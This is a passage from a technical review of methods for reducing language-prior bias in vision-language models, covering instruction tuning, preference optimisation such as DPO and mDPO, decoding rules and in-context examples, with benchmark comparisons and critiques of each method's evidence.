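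They also tested their explanation, that conflict between the backbone's style and the captions' style hinders visual learning, by training models with only one of the two components. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Training | General benchmarks | Vision-centric benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.3 | 43.8 |
| Temporary copy only | 55.4 | 46.1 |
| Token weights only | 55.7 | 47.2 |
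| Both | 55.8 | 47.6 |

The token weights alone produced nearly all of the improvement, and adding the temporary copy contributed 0.4 points or less. On Llama 3.1 8B with the detailed GPT-4 captions, the average score was 47.0 with ordinary training, 45.8 with the copy alone, and 49.9 with the full method. Conflicting style may still matter, but emphasising the words that depend on the image was the more reliable remedy.

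### Tasks that text cannot answer

*V-GIFT* (2026) leaves the loss unchanged and adds examples for which a language prior is useless. The researchers generate three kinds of task automatically:

- **Rotation:** The model sees a picture turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and gives the angle.
- **Colour matching:** The model sees a black-and-white version of a photograph with several marked points and matches each point to its original colour from a shuffled list.
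- **Correspondence:** The model sees two pictures of the same object and chooses which of three points in the second matches a marked point in the first.

The four angles are equally frequent and don't depend on the wording of the question. Without the image, the best a model can do is give each a probability of 25%. The image can therefore add up to ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to the log-probability of the answer, compared with at most 0.39 on average for the photographs in which 90% of the bananas are yellow. For three equally likely points, the maximum is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Once the model has learned the format of these answers, it can lower the loss further only by using the image.

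The added examples amount to 10% of the original instruction data for LLaVA-1.5 and 3% for OneVision-1.5 4B, a newer model with a Qwen3-family backbone. The average over four vision-centric benchmarks rose from 53.6 to 54.5 for LLaVA-1.5 7B, from 57.8 to 58.7 for a version with a Qwen2.5 backbone, and from 65.7 to 66.9 for OneVision-1.5. Over three runs of the method per model, each with a different random seed, the standard deviation of the average was between 0.25 and 0.64 points.

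About three quarters of the gain for OneVision-1.5 came from one benchmark, BLINK, where its score rose from 48.8 to 52.5. BLINK includes questions about matching points in different pictures, much like the correspondence task, so some of this gain may come from training on similar questions. But in the version of LLaVA-1.5 with a Qwen2.5 backbone, training on colour matching alone raised the BLINK score from 40.1 to 41.7, almost as much as training on correspondence alone, which raised it to 42.0.

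The researchers also trained OneVision-1.5 on 3% more ordinary instruction data to check whether longer training explained the improvement. Its average was 65.6, no better than the original 65.7, so the kind of task mattered. The source of the pictures mattered less, since the Qwen2.5 version averaged 58.4 with rotation tasks made from altered views of a single image and 58.2 with tasks made from COCO photographs.

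The effect of the tasks depended heavily on when the model trained on them. In the Qwen2.5 version, mixing them into instruction tuning helped. Training on them in a separate stage before instruction tuning left the average at 57.7 or lowered it to 57.1, depending on the amount. A separate stage afterwards reduced it to 39.9, because the model lost much of its ability to follow other instructions. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks avoided this drop but reached only 58.0. The lack of improvement from the earlier stage suggests that ordinary instruction tuning can undo visual habits learned before it, which is another reason to doubt that PRIOR's gains would fully survive it.

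*V-GIFT* also tests reliance on language priors directly. Total visual integration, which measures how much the image changes the model's internal vectors, rose in LLaVA-1.5 7B from 0.124 to 0.137 on one benchmark but only from 0.1426 to 0.1430 on MMStar. OneVision-1.5's accuracy on the language prior test in *VLind-Bench* rose from 43.0% to 43.6%, averaged over three runs. That increase corresponds to about two of the benchmark's 302 situations, too few to establish an improvement.

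The tasks may explain why this gain was so small. In a rotation task, the text doesn't suggest a likely answer, so the model learns to look at the image when it has nothing else to go on. With the Statue of Liberty holding a sword, the text strongly suggests a wrong answer, and the model has to trust the image over the text, which it may not learn to do from tasks like rotation.

### Negative and counterfactual instructions

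Training on examples where the likely answer is wrong should address language bias more directly. One approach uses negative instructions, which ask about something the picture does not show and are paired with answers that reject the false premise. These examples matter because a model trained mostly on questions about things that are present can lower its loss by learning to say "yes". The dataset LRV-Instruction mixes negative instructions with ordinary ones.

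To encourage a model to use the image, negative examples must ask about objects that are missing but plausible. If the questions about a kitchen ask about giraffes, the model can answer "no" from the text alone, because giraffes are rare in kitchens. If they ask about forks, it has to check the image, since many but not all kitchen photographs show forks.

In a comparison by Zhao and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on LRV-Instruction invented objects in 32.3% of its descriptions on Object HalBench, compared with 46.7% for LLaVA-1.5 7B. The models differed much less in the share of mentioned objects that were invented, which was 22.3% for the LRV-tuned model and 25.1% for LLaVA-1.5. The LRV-tuned model would produce this pattern if it mentioned fewer objects in each description, since it would have fewer chances to make an error. The comparison is also between two finished models,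 so it does not isolate the effect of the negative instructions in LRV-Instruction.

A counterfactual instruction pairs a question with an image that contradicts the usual answer, such as a question about a banana's color with a picture of a green banana. LLaVA-1.5 already got some similar training from the paired photographs in VQA v2, but that dataset probably lacks the examples that contradict a prior most strongly, because such photographs are hard to find. Edited or generated images could supply them.

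The best controlled evidence that visual instruction tuning could correct the imbalance comes from *Words or Vision*, where a thousand tuning examples removed most of the damage from false text in prompts. A language prior stored in the backbone's weights may be harder to overcome than text in the prompt.

Training on counterfactual data can also reduce errors without improving the model's vision, by making it less confident that bananas are yellow. The model will then make fewer errors on green bananas but more on yellow ones in unclear pictures. A fair test would therefore include both clear counterfactual pictures and unclear ordinary ones. If accuracy rises on the counterfactual pictures and falls on the ordinary ones, the training has mostly weakened the prior.

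### Changing how the backbone processes the image

Zhao and colleagues changed the backbone's attention instead of the examples. In ordinary attention, visual and text tokens compete for a total weight of 1. Their dual attention computes the weights for the two kinds of token separately and adds the results:

output = Σ aᵢ · (value of visual token i) + Σ bⱼ · (value of text token j),

where the weights a sum to 1 and the weights b also sum to 1. The image always receives half of the total weight, in every layer and however long the answer becomes. The model can still decide which parts of the image to attend to. They also let visual tokens attend to one another in both directions, whereas text tokens can attend only to earlier text.

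With the same training data, dual attention raised LLaVA-1.5 7B's score from 64.4 to 70.3 on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 grades open-ended answers, and from 31.1 to 32.8 on MM-Vet. Most of the gain on LLaVA-Bench came from the separate weights, since the score was 69.6 even when visual tokens could attend only to earlier ones. Accuracy on TextVQA stayed at 46.0%. Reading text depends heavily on the image, so accuracy there would probably have risen if too little attention had been the main obstacle.

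The full method also uses soft-image guidance, which changes how the model selects words during generation. The guidance alone reduced the share of descriptions with invented objects from 46.7% to 30.4%, and adding dual attention lowered it to 27.9%. Most of this reduction is therefore not evidence that dual attention works.

Zhao and colleagues removed half of the visual tokens from the deeper layers to check whether those layers used the image. LLaVA-1.5's score on LLaVA-Bench fell only from 64.4 to 63.9, while the version with dual attention fell from 70.3 to 10.5. They conclude that dual attention makes the model use visual information in all its layers. But a score of 10.5 looks more like a general breakdown, because a model that had lost some visual detail could still write plausible answers. Removing the tokens may have disrupted a computation that had always assigned a full weight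 of 1 to a complete image.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning*, limit how much information the backbone passes on. Let X be the image and question together, Y the answer and Z the model's internal vectors. Their objective is to maximise

I(Z;Y) − β · I(Z;X),

where I is mutual information. The first term rewards information that helps to predict the answer, and the second penalises everything else that Z retains about the input.

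These quantities are too hard to compute exactly, so the method approximates them. After layer 24 of the 32 in LLaVA-1.5 7B, a small network turns each token's vector into the mean and variance of a distribution. The model draws a new vector from this distribution and mixes it with the original before passing the result on. An added loss keeps the distributions close to a fixed or learned reference distribution. Training therefore tends to remove details that don't improve the answer enough to offset the increase in this loss.

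The penalty applies to both visual and text tokens, so it does not favour the image. A strong enough penalty could increase language bias. If the model can already predict "yellow" from the text with 90% probability, discarding the colour in the picture lets it keep less information and reduces accuracy only slightly on ordinary bananas. The penalty that Oh and colleagues use is too small to make this likely, with β at about 0.00002 for a model with 4,096 numbers per vector.

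They designed the method for inputs that differ from the training data, such as noisy pictures and questions with typos. With the fixed reference distribution, the score for open-ended answers rose from 62.3 to 64.4 when both picture and question were altered, but fell from 77.8 to 76.1 on clean inputs. The average on four general benchmarks was 50.9, the same as with ordinary tuning. Accuracy on POPE improved for both clean and altered pictures. They speculate that this is because the bottleneck stops the model from relying on partial cues such as text, but they did not test this explanation with counterfactual images.

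Two methods that train the model to keep more visual information, rather than compress the input, also improved results on POPE but did worse on open-ended questions. Better results on POPE therefore do not show that compressing the input reduces reliance on text.

### How the gains compare

Three of the recipes have results for the same model and benchmark, LLaVA-1.5 7B on MMStar. Ordinary tuning scored between 33.5% and 33.7% in all three papers. Language Bias Regularization raised the score by 0.3 points and *V-GIFT* by 1.1, while the bottleneck left it unchanged or lowered it by 0.2. MMStar has 1,500 questions, so a score near 34% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of this uncertainty, but differences of a few tenths of a point are still weak evidence of a real effect.

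The other results are harder to compare because they come from different benchmarks and models.

| Recipe | Backbones | Change from ordinary training | Closest test of language bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language Bias Regularization | 3B to 13B | +0.3 to +2.0 on MMStar | Errors in 100 descriptions, 155 to 121 |
| PRIOR | 3B and 8B | +3.9 on MMStar (3B, best scores) | POPE, +5.5 (3B, best scores) |
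| Decoupled Proxy Alignment | 1.5B to 32B | +0.3 to +2.9 on eight benchmarks (7B to 9B) | NaturalBench, +0.5 to +4.4 |
| *V-GIFT* | 4B and 7B | +0.9 to +1.2 on four benchmarks | *VLind-Bench*, +0.6 |
| Bottleneck tuning | 7B and 13B | 0.0 to +0.2 on four benchmarks (7B) | POPE with altered pictures |
| Dual attention alone | 7B | +5.9 on LLaVA-Bench | Removal of visual tokens |

Only *V-GIFT* includes a benchmark designed to measure language priors, and its gain on that benchmark was its least convincing result. The other evidence comes from general benchmarks and hallucination tests. A model can improve on these by perceiving more, following the format better or writing more cautiously, without becoming more likely to correctly report something unusual in an image.

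Four of the six papers rely mainly or partly on LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, because changing instruction tuning requires the original data and often the model's state before tuning. Chen and Li could not apply their penalty to Qwen2.5-VL for this reason, and *V-GIFT* and Zhao and colleagues report similar obstacles with other models. OneVision-1.5, which has public training data, is the most recent complete model in the group, but the researchers tested only its 4-billion-parameter version.

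Only Decoupled Proxy Alignment has results for backbones larger than 13 billion parameters. Its gain on vision-centric benchmarks was 5.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.9 at 3 billion, 3.0 at 14 billion and 1.7 at 32 billion. On general benchmarks, the two largest models did slightly worse than with ordinary training. The vision-centric gain did not shrink steadily with size, but these results give little reason to expect large gains in the biggest current models.

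Differences between models with ordinary tuning can be much larger than the effects of these recipes. On the language prior test of *VLind-Bench*, LLaVA-1.5 13B was right in 20.9% of all cases, while OneVision-1.5 4B, which has a much smaller backbone, was right in 43.0%. The newer model has a different encoder, backbone, image resolution and training set, and any of these could account for the 22-point difference.

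## What preference training, decoding and in-context examples reveal about the cause

A tuned model that calls a green banana yellow may still have the visual evidence for "green". Researchers can test this by changing the prompt or the rule for choosing words without changing the weights. If the model then answers "green", it must already have had the evidence. Preference training is a less direct test because it changes the weights, but it often uses so few examples that it probably corrects how the model uses the visual information it already has more than it adds new visual skills.

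### The DPO loss

Preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question about the same image. One answer, y_w, is preferred and the other, y_l, is rejected. The derivation in Pi and colleagues' paper starts from the assumption that every answer has a reward r, and that people prefer y_w with probability σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If a model maximises the reward while staying close to its starting point, then

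r(y) = β · log [p_after(y|x,v) / p_before(y|x,v)] + c(x,v),

where "before" means before preference training and β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. The last term depends only on the question and the image, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The logarithm is the multimodal gain R, which gives the loss

L_DPO = −log σ(β · (R_w − R_l)).

At the start both gains are zero, so the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With β = 0.1, a difference of 20 between the gains lowers the loss to 0.13.

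Each R is the sum of a text-only gain B and a change in the image contribution, ΔI. The difference therefore has two parts:

R_w − R_l = (B_w − B_l) + (ΔI_w − ΔI_l).

In preference training, a model can lower the loss by learning that answers like y_w are better regardless of the image, or by relying more on the image to choose between y_w and the rejected answer. The loss is the same either way, as in visual instruction tuning.

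### Rejected answers that follow the prior

Pi and colleagues wanted the rejected answers to resemble what the model says when it relies on its prior. They used about 168,000 existing image descriptions and answers as the preferred ones and made the rejected ones in two ways. In one, they added noise to the vision encoder's output and had LLaVA-1.5 answer from the noisy output. In the other, they had LLaVA-1.5's backbone rewrite the correct answer with errors that would be "common in reality". An example in their prompt changes an apple's colour from black to yellow.

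Preference training reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's descriptions with invented objects on Object HalBench from 45.9% to 31.9%, and raised its MM-Vet score from 31.7 to 36.8. Supervised training on the preferred answers alone raised the MM-Vet score only to 33.3, so the rejected answers contributed to the gain. During preference training, the log-probability of the preferred answers stayed roughly constant while that of the rejected ones fell. One would expect this if the model could already produce the right answers and the training mainly made wrong ones less likely.

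However, the model can also learn from the text of the pairs alone. Other models, including GPT-4V, wrote many of the preferred answers, so these may differ in style from the rejected ones. The rewritten answers are also meant to be more typical than the truth, so a model could learn to favour unusual answers without looking at the picture. This would make it more accurate on black apples but less accurate on ordinary ones.

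A smaller experiment partly controls for style. The MM-Vet score was 32.4 when LLaVA-1.5 7B produced the rejected answers from undistorted images, and 34.3 when it produced them from distorted images. The distortion seems to have helped, but MM-Vet is a small benchmark and the difference is only a few questions.

### Learning the preference without the image

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, tested whether DPO needs the images. They trained Bunny, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 grades answers to questions about pictures, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

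The model had evidently learned from the wording alone which answers people or graders prefer. But DPO with images had raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 on a scale of 0 to 6. The experiment therefore shows that the images added nothing to a small gain, and leaves open whether preference training can teach a model to use them.

To force the image to matter, Wang and colleagues added a second comparison in which the answer stays the same and only the image changes. The preferred image v_w is the original, and the rejected image v_l is a random crop of less than 20% of it:

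L_image = −log σ(β · [R(y_w, v_w) − R(y_w, v_l)]).

The model cannot lower this loss by relying on wording alone, because the wording is identical on both sides. An additional "anchor" term, −log σ(β · R_w), penalises the model if the preferred answer becomes less probable. Plain DPO often lets this happen, because its loss also falls when both answers lose probability and the rejected one loses more.

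With the combined loss, called mDPO, 42% of Bunny's MMHalBench answers contained hallucinations, compared with 56% after plain DPO and 58% before preference training. Some of the drop may have come from more cautious answers. On another benchmark, AMBER, Bunny's descriptions covered 67.4% of the objects in the pictures after mDPO, down from 75.6%. But LLaVA-1.5 7B's coverage rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.4%, while the share of its AMBER descriptions with hallucinations fell from 34.7% to 24.5%.

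### Penalising the text-only gain

Chen and Li tracked R and B while they trained LLaVA-1.5 7B with DPO on 5,700 pairs from RLHF-V, a dataset of human corrections. For the preferred answers, the text-only gain rose faster than the multimodal gain, so the image contribution fell. During instruction tuning, the two gains had risen together and the image contribution had stayed about the same.

The image contribution can fall for the preferred answers even if the model uses the image more when choosing between answers. Suppose the contribution drops by 1 for the preferred answer and by 4 for the rejected one. The image then adds 3 more to the preferred answer's advantage than it did before. Chen and Li base their conclusion on the preferred answers, although the loss depends on the difference between preferred and rejected answers. They found the same general pattern in Qwen2.5-VL 3B, but its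 multimodal and text-only gains were further apart, which they interpret as less reliance on language priors.

In Chen and Li's human evaluation of image descriptions, the model trained with plain DPO invented far fewer objects than the instruction-tuned model but made more errors of almost every other kind, such as wrong attributes, numbers and relations. They conclude that the DPO model had imitated the language of the preferred answers without getting better at interpreting the pictures.

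One of their counting rules may have contributed to this result. If a model invented an object, the checkers ignored any further errors about that object. So if a model stops inventing a red car and describes a real one instead, any error it makes about the real car's colour now counts.

Their Language Bias Penalty adds a term that pushes the text-only gain below zero:

L_penalty = −log σ(−β · B).

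The training objective combines the penalty with DPO and a margin term, which has the same formula as the anchor in mDPO. The margin term pushes R up and the penalty pushes B down, so together they reward a larger image contribution. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B.

| Measure | Before | DPO | DPO with margin | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHalBench, answers with hallucinations | 59% | 66% | 54% | 43% |
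| AMBER, descriptions with hallucinations | 39.1% | 21.6% | 25.9% | 18.5% |
| AMBER, objects covered | 50.5% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Object HalBench, descriptions with invented objects | 53.6% | 11.0% | 15.8% | 12.3% |

Plain DPO did best on Object HalBench and worst on MMHalBench. Chen and Li suggest that a model can do well on Object HalBench by repeatedly describing a few obvious objects. MMHalBench also has a weakness, because GPT-4 compares each answer with a text about the picture, without access to the picture itself.

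The margin term alone lowered the MMHalBench rate from 66% to 54%. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on the same model, mDPO lowered it from 65% to 54%. The preference data differed, but the similar drops suggest that much of mDPO's improvement on this benchmark could come from the anchor rather than the image comparison.

The penalty's further reduction, from 54% to 43%, is harder to explain as caution, because the model still covered about as many objects on AMBER. The training was also very short. It made three passes through the 5,700 pairs, less than 1% of the number of examples in LLaVA-1.5's instruction tuning, and took 1.4 hours on four processors. The model probably did not learn to recognise many new things in that time, so it must have made better use of what it could already recognise, or learned to leave out its guesses.

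MMHalBench has 96 questions, so 11 percentage points are about 11 answers. The size of the reduction also depends on the training data. When Chen and Li trained on VLFeedback, a different preference dataset, the penalty improved on DPO with margin by only one or two points, whether they used 1,000, 10,000 or 30,000 pairs.

A model could satisfy this penalty, like their penalty for instruction tuning, without making more use of the image. It only has to detect that there is no image and give every description a low probability. The cropped images in mDPO make this shortcut harder, because the model receives an image in both cases.

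### Fewer hallucinations with the same prior

Most of these results come from hallucination benchmarks, whose images usually show ordinary scenes. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also tested preference-trained models on the counterfactual images of *VLind-Bench*.

To make rejected answers, they masked the image entirely and recorded what LLaVA-1.5 7B answered from the question alone. They did the same with the question masked, to collect answers with irrelevant visual detail. An answer given without the image is not always wrong. A model that guesses "brown" for a bear will be right about a brown bear and wrong about a polar bear. They therefore replaced the DPO loss for these pairs with

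L = (1 − s^q) / q, where s = σ(β · (R_w − R_l)).

As q approaches 0, this loss approaches the ordinary DPO loss. When q is 1, it equals 1 − s, which gives less weight to pairs that are hard for the model to rank correctly. Such pairs are more likely to contain a "rejected" answer that is right. The method adjusts q during training.

| Model and measure | Before | DPO | mDPO | Masked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
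| 7B, *VLind-Bench* language prior test | 0.0% | 25.4% | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| 7B, descriptions with invented objects | 53.6% | 32.0% | 35.3% | 25.7% |
| 13B, *VLind-Bench* language prior test | 20.9% | 21.2% | 16.9% | 25.1% |
| 13B, descriptions with invented objects | 53.3% | 25.8% | 30.3% | 23.7% |

The 7B model's improvement from 0% to 44% doesn't necessarily mean that it uses images more. A model that always answers "true" would also start at 0%, and any training that stops it from doing so can raise the score a lot, even if its use of images stays the same. The mDPO version may simply have kept answering "true".

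The 13B model is more informative because its score did not start at zero. DPO halved the share of descriptions with invented objects but left the language prior score almost unchanged, and mDPO lowered that score. Even with the masked inputs, the score rose by only 4.2 points, or about 13 of the benchmark's 302 situations. A model can therefore invent fewer objects in ordinary scenes and still prefer the usual answer when a picture contradicts it.

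### Amplifying the image during decoding

Decoding methods change how the model chooses each word, using probabilities that it already computes. The rule behind several of them follows from Bayes' rule. For a given question x,

log p(y|x,v) = log p(v|x,y) + log p(y|x) − log p(v|x).

Zhao and colleagues multiply the first term on the right, which measures how well the picture fits the answer, by a factor λ. Solving the equation for log p(v|x,y), substituting the result and dropping terms that are the same for every answer gives

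score(y) = log p(y|x) + λ · [log p(y|x,v) − log p(y|x)].

This is the logarithm of the language prior plus λ times the image contribution. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary decoding, setting it to 0 removes the image's effect, and setting it above 1 gives the image more weight than usual. Zhao and colleagues found that values between 1.5 and 2 worked best.

The rule raises the likelihood ratio to the power λ. In the banana example, with a prior of 18 to 1 for yellow and a likelihood ratio of 10 for green, the odds of green become 10^λ/18. Ordinary decoding gives "yellow", but the model answers "green" for any λ above 1.26. At λ = 1.5, for example, the odds of green are 1.76. If the vision encoder had lost the colour, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and no value of λ would help. So when this rule corrects an answer, it is evidence that the model had useful image information.

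The rule can also create errors. Suppose greenish light makes a picture of a yellow banana favour green by 8 to 1. With λ = 1, the odds of green are 8/18, or about 0.44, so the model correctly answers "yellow". Raising λ to 1.5 increases the odds to 1.26, and the model wrongly answers "green".

The correction that Lin and colleagues use to match captions to images, p(t|i)/p(t)^α, is closely related. Dividing the decoding score by λ gives

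log p(y|x,v) − (1 − 1/λ) · log p(y|x),

which has the same form, with α = 1 − 1/λ. A λ of 2 corresponds to an α of 0.5, while dividing out the prior completely, with α = 1, would require an infinite λ. Their method scores whole captions, whereas the decoding rule applies to one token at a time.

Lin and colleagues tested the correction with LLaVA-1.5 on Winoground and EqBen, two benchmarks in which each example has two images and two captions. A model gets a point only if it chooses the right caption for both images, so always preferring the more common caption scores zero. They estimated p(t) by giving the model an image of random noise. With α = 1, the score rose from 36.3% to 44.3% on Winoground and from 25.7% to 42.9% on EqBen. Random guessing would score 25%. The weights had not changed, so in the examples the correction fixed, the model already had enough information to choose correctly,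 but the prior had led it to the wrong caption.

The same correction lowers accuracy when the prior helps identify the right caption. In part of the ARO benchmark, the wrong captions are scrambled sentences, which a language model can reject without the image. The captioning model BLIP scored 99.5% there with its prior and 44.5% after the full correction. On SugarCrepe, whose wrong captions are plausible sentences, a partial correction did better than no correction or the full one.

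### Why contrastive decoding and soft-image guidance differ

The decoding rule needs an estimate of what the model would predict without the image. Visual contrastive decoding obtains this estimate by distorting the image with noise, and a related method, VDD-None, removes the image. Zhao and colleagues' soft-image guidance uses a learned placeholder. In both stages of visual training, they replace 10% of the images with a set of 576 trainable vectors, matching the number of visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5. During decoding, these vectors replace the image in the text-only run.

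The table compares the methods on LLaVA-1.5 7B. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token, while sampling draws at random from the likely ones.

| Method | Invented objects, greedy | Invented objects, sampling | MMBench, greedy | MMBench, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 46.71% | 56.66% | 64.61% | 56.96% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 47.40% | 49.83% | 64.69% | 60.91% |
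| VDD-None | 46.71% | 57.34% | 64.52% | 62.97% |
| Soft-image guidance | 30.36% | 29.14% | 66.92% | 63.49% |

With greedy decoding, visual contrastive decoding barely changed the share of descriptions with invented objects, which rose from 46.71% to 47.40%, a difference of about two descriptions in 300. With sampling, visual contrastive decoding reduced the share by nearly seven percentage points.

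This contrast may arise because a λ above 1 also sharpens the distribution, so sampling picks unlikely words less often. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a noisy image can make the model's predictions close to random. If so, subtracting them barely changes the ranking of the words, and the method does little except sharpen the distribution. Sharpening would help sampling but not change greedy decoding, which already takes the top word. On MMBench, too, both contrastive methods improved the sampled answers, but these still scored below ordinary greedy decoding.

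The failure with greedy decoding does not show that the model lacked image evidence. A photograph of a kitchen makes "fork" more probable than it would be with no image, even if the photograph contains no fork. The image contribution to "fork" is then positive, and a larger λ increases it along with the contributions to objects that are present. The method can correct errors that come from the text-only prior, but not errors that come from the rest of the image.

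Soft-image guidance did much better, but its model was also trained differently. Because the model was trained to answer without an image, its estimate of the text-only probability is probably more reliable, and the training may also have changed how it answers with an image. Separating these effects would require the newly trained model's result with λ = 1, which the comparison lacks. The result is therefore not evidence about what the original LLaVA-1.5 had in its visual tokens. The learned vectors account for only part of the improvement, since a variant that used a blank image instead reached 34.41%.

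### Examples in the prompt

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, from October 2026, puts solved examples into the prompt to test whether a model has visual evidence that its priors suppress. Asked how many legs a three-legged peacock has, a model may answer "2". The researchers first show it pictures of other animals, such as a dog with five legs, with the right answers, and then ask about the peacock. If the model now answers "3", it could already count the legs.

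The researchers used five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming an animal's colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, judging which way an object faces, and judging the position of one object relative to another. The main test had 650 pictures in which the usual answer was right and 510 counterfactual ones. Two people labelled each picture without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept only the pictures that both people labelled with that answer. The examples in each prompt had a balanced mix of answers where possible, so that a model could not gain by copying the most frequent one.

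All five models of about 30 billion parameters did better with 16 examples.

| Model | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.9% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 49.1% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1% | 74.5% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.2% | 86.6% |

In the two largest Qwen3-VL models, the gains came almost entirely from the counterfactual pictures. The 235-billion-parameter version improved by 27.2 percentage points on the counterfactual pictures and by 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on the former and lost 1.6 on the latter.

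Accuracy on the ordinary pictures was already near its maximum, so it had little room to improve. But that high accuracy also makes it unlikely that the examples merely taught the answer format, because a model that could not follow the format would have failed on the ordinary pictures too.

The examples may have worked by weakening the prior. A prompt in which animals have two, three, four and five legs equally often is good evidence that the usual number is a poor predictor. Weakening the prior has the same effect as raising α in Lin and colleagues' correction, and it should have the same drawback when the visual evidence is weak. The results on counting, the hardest task, fit this prediction. With examples, Qwen3-VL 32B gained 32.6 points on counterfactual animals but lost 7.0 on ordinary ones.

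On either account, the models had not used evidence that was available to them. Smaller models benefited less from the examples. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL responded much the same when the answers in the examples were shuffled, so they were barely using the examples' content. When judging which way an object faces, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 11.5 points lower on counterfactual pictures with examples than without.

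The researchers also looked for the part of the input that triggers the usual answer. Using a method that assigns words to visual tokens, they identified the tokens that the backbone represents as, for example, "peacock" and those it represents as "leg". With 16 examples in the prompt, the models attended less to the "peacock" tokens and more to the "leg" tokens. When the researchers removed the examples and blocked the "peacock" tokens while the model answered, counting accuracy rose by 14.2 points for Qwen3-VL 32B and 17.9 points for Gemma 4 31B. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped less on all five tasks.

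The picture itself can therefore activate the prior. When the model recognises a peacock, it also retrieves the usual number of legs. In the study, "training prior" covers expectations learned from text or from images. Two of the tasks, on direction and position, concern typical poses and layouts, which a model could well have learned from images.

Examples helped less where the visual skill was weak. On the counterfactual animals, the gains were smaller when there were four or five legs to count. The researchers also tested counting on 450 pictures of 8 to 16 simple shapes, which have no usual number. The examples did not reliably improve accuracy on these pictures, and with 10 or 15 shapes accuracy was lower with them than without.
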